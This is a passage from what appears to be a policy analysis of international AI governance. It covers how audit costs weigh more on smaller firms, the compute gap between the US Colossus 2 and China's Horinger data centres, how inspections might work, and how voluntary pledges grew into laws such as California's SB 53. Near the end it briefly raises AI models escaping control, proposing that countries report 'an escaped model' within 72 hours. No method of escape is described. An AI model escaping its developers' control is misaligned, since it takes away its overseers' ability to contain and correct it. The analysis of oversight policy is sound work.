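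Compliance costs fall more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can influence common standards more easily. Revenue thresholds like California's reduce the unequal cost burden but not large firms' influence over standards. A public fund that paid for audits would also help with the cost burden.

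### Leaders and laggards pay different prices

The same compute limit can burden one country far more than another. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November, estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 29 days at Colossus 2 would take about 414 days at Horinger.

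An agreement could cap each training run at the amount of computing China's Horinger site can do in 90 days. The American site, Colossus 2, would reach that cap in a little over six days. The cap would barely affect Horinger but would make most of Colossus 2's advantage useless for training. A freeze on the number of chips would instead favor the United States, which would keep a site 14 times as powerful, while China would have to give up its chance of catching up.

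Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China, since China could connect several data centres. The Korea Times reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. If both countries halved their capacity, the five-to-one ratio would remain, which China might resent as Japan came to resent its smaller share of battleships under the Washington treaty. Under an equal ceiling, the United States would have to switch off most of its chips before China switched off any.

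Inspections also pose different risks to each country, because they could reveal the United States' more advanced methods and China's weaker chips. Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work, and an inspection could confirm Bessent's view that China is many years behind. Balancing these risks would probably require an exchange, such as access to chips for use at monitored sites in return for a ceiling on training. American policy is currently moving away from such an exchange.

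Countries in neither position also have reasons for suspicion. Sinha notes that every measure in Amodei's essay for slowing China would also slow India. The EU has only about 5% of the world's capacity, so its influence comes mainly from the size of its market.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

The Korea Times recommends starting with voluntary pledges and independent evaluation, then moving to binding rules and an international body that enforces them. There is some evidence that this can work. Companies promised the White House in 2023 to let outsiders test their models and promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. When California then made the frameworks compulsory, most large developers already had something to publish. The law was easier to pass because it required little that they hadn't already promised.

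SB 53 also copied the weaknesses of those promises. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but each chose its own, and the law doesn't require a common one. Governments can also drop requirements, as Trump did in January 2025 when he rescinded the 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs. Homeland Security Newswire says the 2026 accord is less detailed than the voluntary commitments of 2023. A government that has a voluntary accord may also feel less pressure to pass a law.

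The largest recent changes followed incidents. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for writing his September essay, and Claude Mythos Preview changed Anthropic's position on testing. This suggests that small steps are useful mainly if they build something governments will need after the next incident, such as a chip register, a trained inspectorate or a shared definition of an incident. A statement that humans should stay in control would not give governments anything of this kind.

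By this standard, the most promising first steps are domestic ones that don't require the United States or China to admit foreign inspectors. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to publish its testing framework and make it binding, and to have an industry body or public agency choose and pay the auditors. They suggest that China define what companies must report and give its evaluators enough computing power. They also point to a scheme from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, which classes models as green if they are safe to publish in full, yellow if they need a staged or restricted release, and red if they must be held for review.

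If both countries required companies to report an escaped model within, say, 72 hours, and used the same definition, their governments would have comparable reports to exchange through the incident channel. Each could check the other's reports against what its own intelligence agencies had seen. A government would earn some trust by repeatedly reporting incidents its rival already knew about. If it left them out, the rival would have a good reason to demand inspections before signing anything more ambitious.
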